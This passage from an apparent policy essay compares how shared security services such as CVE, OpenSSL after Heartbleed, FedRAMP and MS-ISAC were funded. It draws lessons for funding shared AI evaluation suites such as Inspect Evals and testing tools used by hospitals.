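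Besides costing money, these backups can make the catalogue less useful. It works because everybody uses the same number for the same flaw. If one flaw has three numbers, somebody has to keep track of which ones match, and a hospital searching for the wrong one could miss a repair. Similarly, if each country builds its own AI test suite in case the shared one closes, their scores may no longer be comparable.

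CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract before the extension ran out. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the catalogue now has a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said the catalogue used to compete with other projects for leftover money. Neither side has disclosed the new contract's value, and MITRE has refused to show the contract to a member of the programme's board.

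The CVE funding scare ended too quickly to show whether users would have paid. A commentator in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* claims that the CVE Foundation had lined up more than enough money to take over, but offers no evidence. If that were true, CISA's renewal would have displaced private money. Government funding for AI testing could do the same, and as long as a government pays, nobody learns what users would have contributed.

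### OpenSSL: the fund that came after the disaster

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts the traffic between websites and their visitors. By early 2014, a large share of websites depended on it. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that supported it, said that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year and that only one person worked on the software full time.

The foundation also earned money from contracts, but never more than $1 million a year. Clients paid it to add a feature they needed or to get the software certified for government use. They had much less reason to pay someone to look for mistakes in the existing code, because that would have helped their competitors just as much.

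One of those mistakes became known as Heartbleed. Two computers using OpenSSL could check that their connection was still working. One sent a short message and stated its length, and the other sent the message back. But the software didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back that byte and nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory. This could include passwords and encryption keys.

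The Heartbleed bug had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years when researchers announced it in April 2014. About half a million websites were vulnerable, and the fix was only a few lines of code.

Small donors sent the foundation about $9,000 over the next week. Later that month, the Linux Foundation announced a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a review of the code, and supported other neglected software.

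These companies could have afforded $100,000 a year before Heartbleed. Heartbleed showed them how much damage poor maintenance could do, and the Linux Foundation gave them a fund to pay into. Nearly all of OpenSSL's other users still paid nothing, but the fund could work because a few rich companies could easily cover the cost.

A similar fund could probably support Inspect Evals. Its maintainers estimate that three full-time staff cost £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year, which ten developers could cover by paying £36,000 each a year. MS-ISAC's members would find this harder because their service costs far more and few of them have money to spare.

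Google and a group of volunteer programmers reacted differently to OpenSSL's problems, and each began maintaining their own version. This duplicated some work, but a new mistake in OpenSSL wouldn't automatically affect the other two.

A faulty AI safety test may never cause a failure as obvious as Heartbleed. If a shared biosecurity test has a badly configured tool, for example, it may rate every model as safe, and users would then have no reason to start a fund.

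### FedRAMP: waiting for somebody else to go first

The US government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that federal agencies wouldn't each have to review the security of the same cloud services. GSA, which also runs USAi, manages the programme. The first agency to approve a service does work that benefits all the others, which creates a funding problem even though the programme's money hasn't suddenly run out.

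Under the traditional arrangement, a cloud company pays an independent assessor and finds an agency to sponsor it. The agency's staff read the assessor's report, ask the company to fix any problems and formally accept the remaining risk. They then monitor the service. Other agencies can reuse this work. They still have to make their own decision and check their settings, but that takes much less time.

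As an invented example, suppose a cloud service would be worth $200,000 a year to each of ten agencies for the next three years. Sponsoring it costs $300,000 in staff time, and reusing another agency's review costs $50,000. An agency that sponsors the service now gains $600,000 and spends $300,000, for a net gain of $300,000. If it waits a year and another agency sponsors the service in the meantime, it gains $400,000 and spends $50,000, for a net gain of $350,000.

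Each agency would therefore like another to go first. If all ten wait a year, they lose $2 million in benefits because each is trying to save $250,000. In general, an agency that expects another to act within a year does better by waiting if the saving exceeds a year's benefit from the service.

Making reviews easier to reuse can make this problem worse. In 2022, Congress told agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP authorisation is adequate. This should reduce duplication, but if it lowers the cost of reuse from $50,000 to $20,000, an agency that lets another go first saves $280,000 instead of $250,000.

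Agencies can also bypass the programme. When GAO surveyed 24 agencies in 2019, 15 said they didn't always use FedRAMP, and one of them had 90 cloud services that hadn't been authorised through it.

The government has tried to reduce the need for sponsors. Until 2024, a board from GSA and the Defense and Homeland Security departments reviewed a few services each year on behalf of all agencies. In 2025, GSA began testing FedRAMP 20x, a more automated process that lets some companies apply without a sponsor. Agencies could also share the cost. In the example, one full review and nine cheaper ones cost $750,000, or $75,000 for each of the ten agencies.

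Hospitals could get stuck in the same way with a new AI note-taking tool. The first hospital to test it thoroughly and publish the results would pay for testing that the rest could use. A central provider could pay that hospital for the extra work if it shared its methods as well as its results. The others could then repeat the most important checks on their own records.

### Unwilling, unable or caught by the calendar

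| Service | Who benefited | Who paid at first | What changed | Did users then pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | Government institutes, independent evaluators, researchers | Mostly AISI, with volunteer work | AISI's contract fell short of rising demand | Barely: most of the known donations came from individuals' philanthropic budgets |
| MS-ISAC | State and local governments | Federal government | Federal support ended | Some did, and states paid for many others |
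| CVE | Almost everyone who uses software | Federal government, with work by companies | The contract nearly lapsed | No: the government renewed it, and some users built alternatives |
| OpenSSL | Websites and their visitors | A few clients and small donors | Heartbleed | Thirteen large companies did, and most users didn't |
| FedRAMP | Federal agencies and cloud companies | Cloud companies and the first agency | The government reduced the need for a sponsor | Later agencies mostly paid for their own smaller reviews |

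Several of these services showed warning signs. OpenSSL had one full-time developer, MS-ISAC and CVE each depended heavily on one government agency, and Inspect Evals had slow repairs and users who repeated its checks. These signs don't prove that a service will fail, since many small software projects have a single maintainer for years without a disaster.

Users who didn't pay had different reasons. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Kentucky left MS-ISAC after a review found that membership was a poor use of money. Kentucky wasn't obviously free-riding, since it also gave up the members' services. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access to shared information about attacks.

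North Dakota's security chief wanted to pay for a statewide membership with a federal cybersecurity grant, but the grant's rules didn't allow it, according to StateScoop. The federal government later relaxed the rules. Other states had already passed their budgets when the bill arrived, and might have been willing and able to pay a year later.

It can be hard to tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to pay. A state with a deficit still has billions of dollars, so leaving MS-ISAC is partly a decision that other things matter more. A small town may not have that choice. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of respondents from local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Even a free service is of little use to a town whose staff don't have time to read its warnings.

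MS-ISAC's offers to small governments included six months of deferred billing, a 50% discount and free membership. Towns' responses to these offers could help show why some don't join. A town that joins when billing is deferred probably needed more time to pay. One that joins only at half price either can't afford the full fee or doesn't think the service is worth it. One that doesn't join even when membership is free may need staff or a more useful service.

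A central provider of AI tests could make similar offers to randomly chosen hospitals before it started charging everyone. It could also give some hospitals cash equal to the fee. A hospital that used the cash to join would have been short of money, so subsidies would make sense. One that spent it on something else would have had other priorities, so the provider would need to show that the tests were worth buying, or the government would have to require them.

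Enough notice would help users who only need time to budget. CISA announced the final end of its support for MS-ISAC in late September 2025, only days before the money stopped. Many states were already in financial years that had begun on 1 July.
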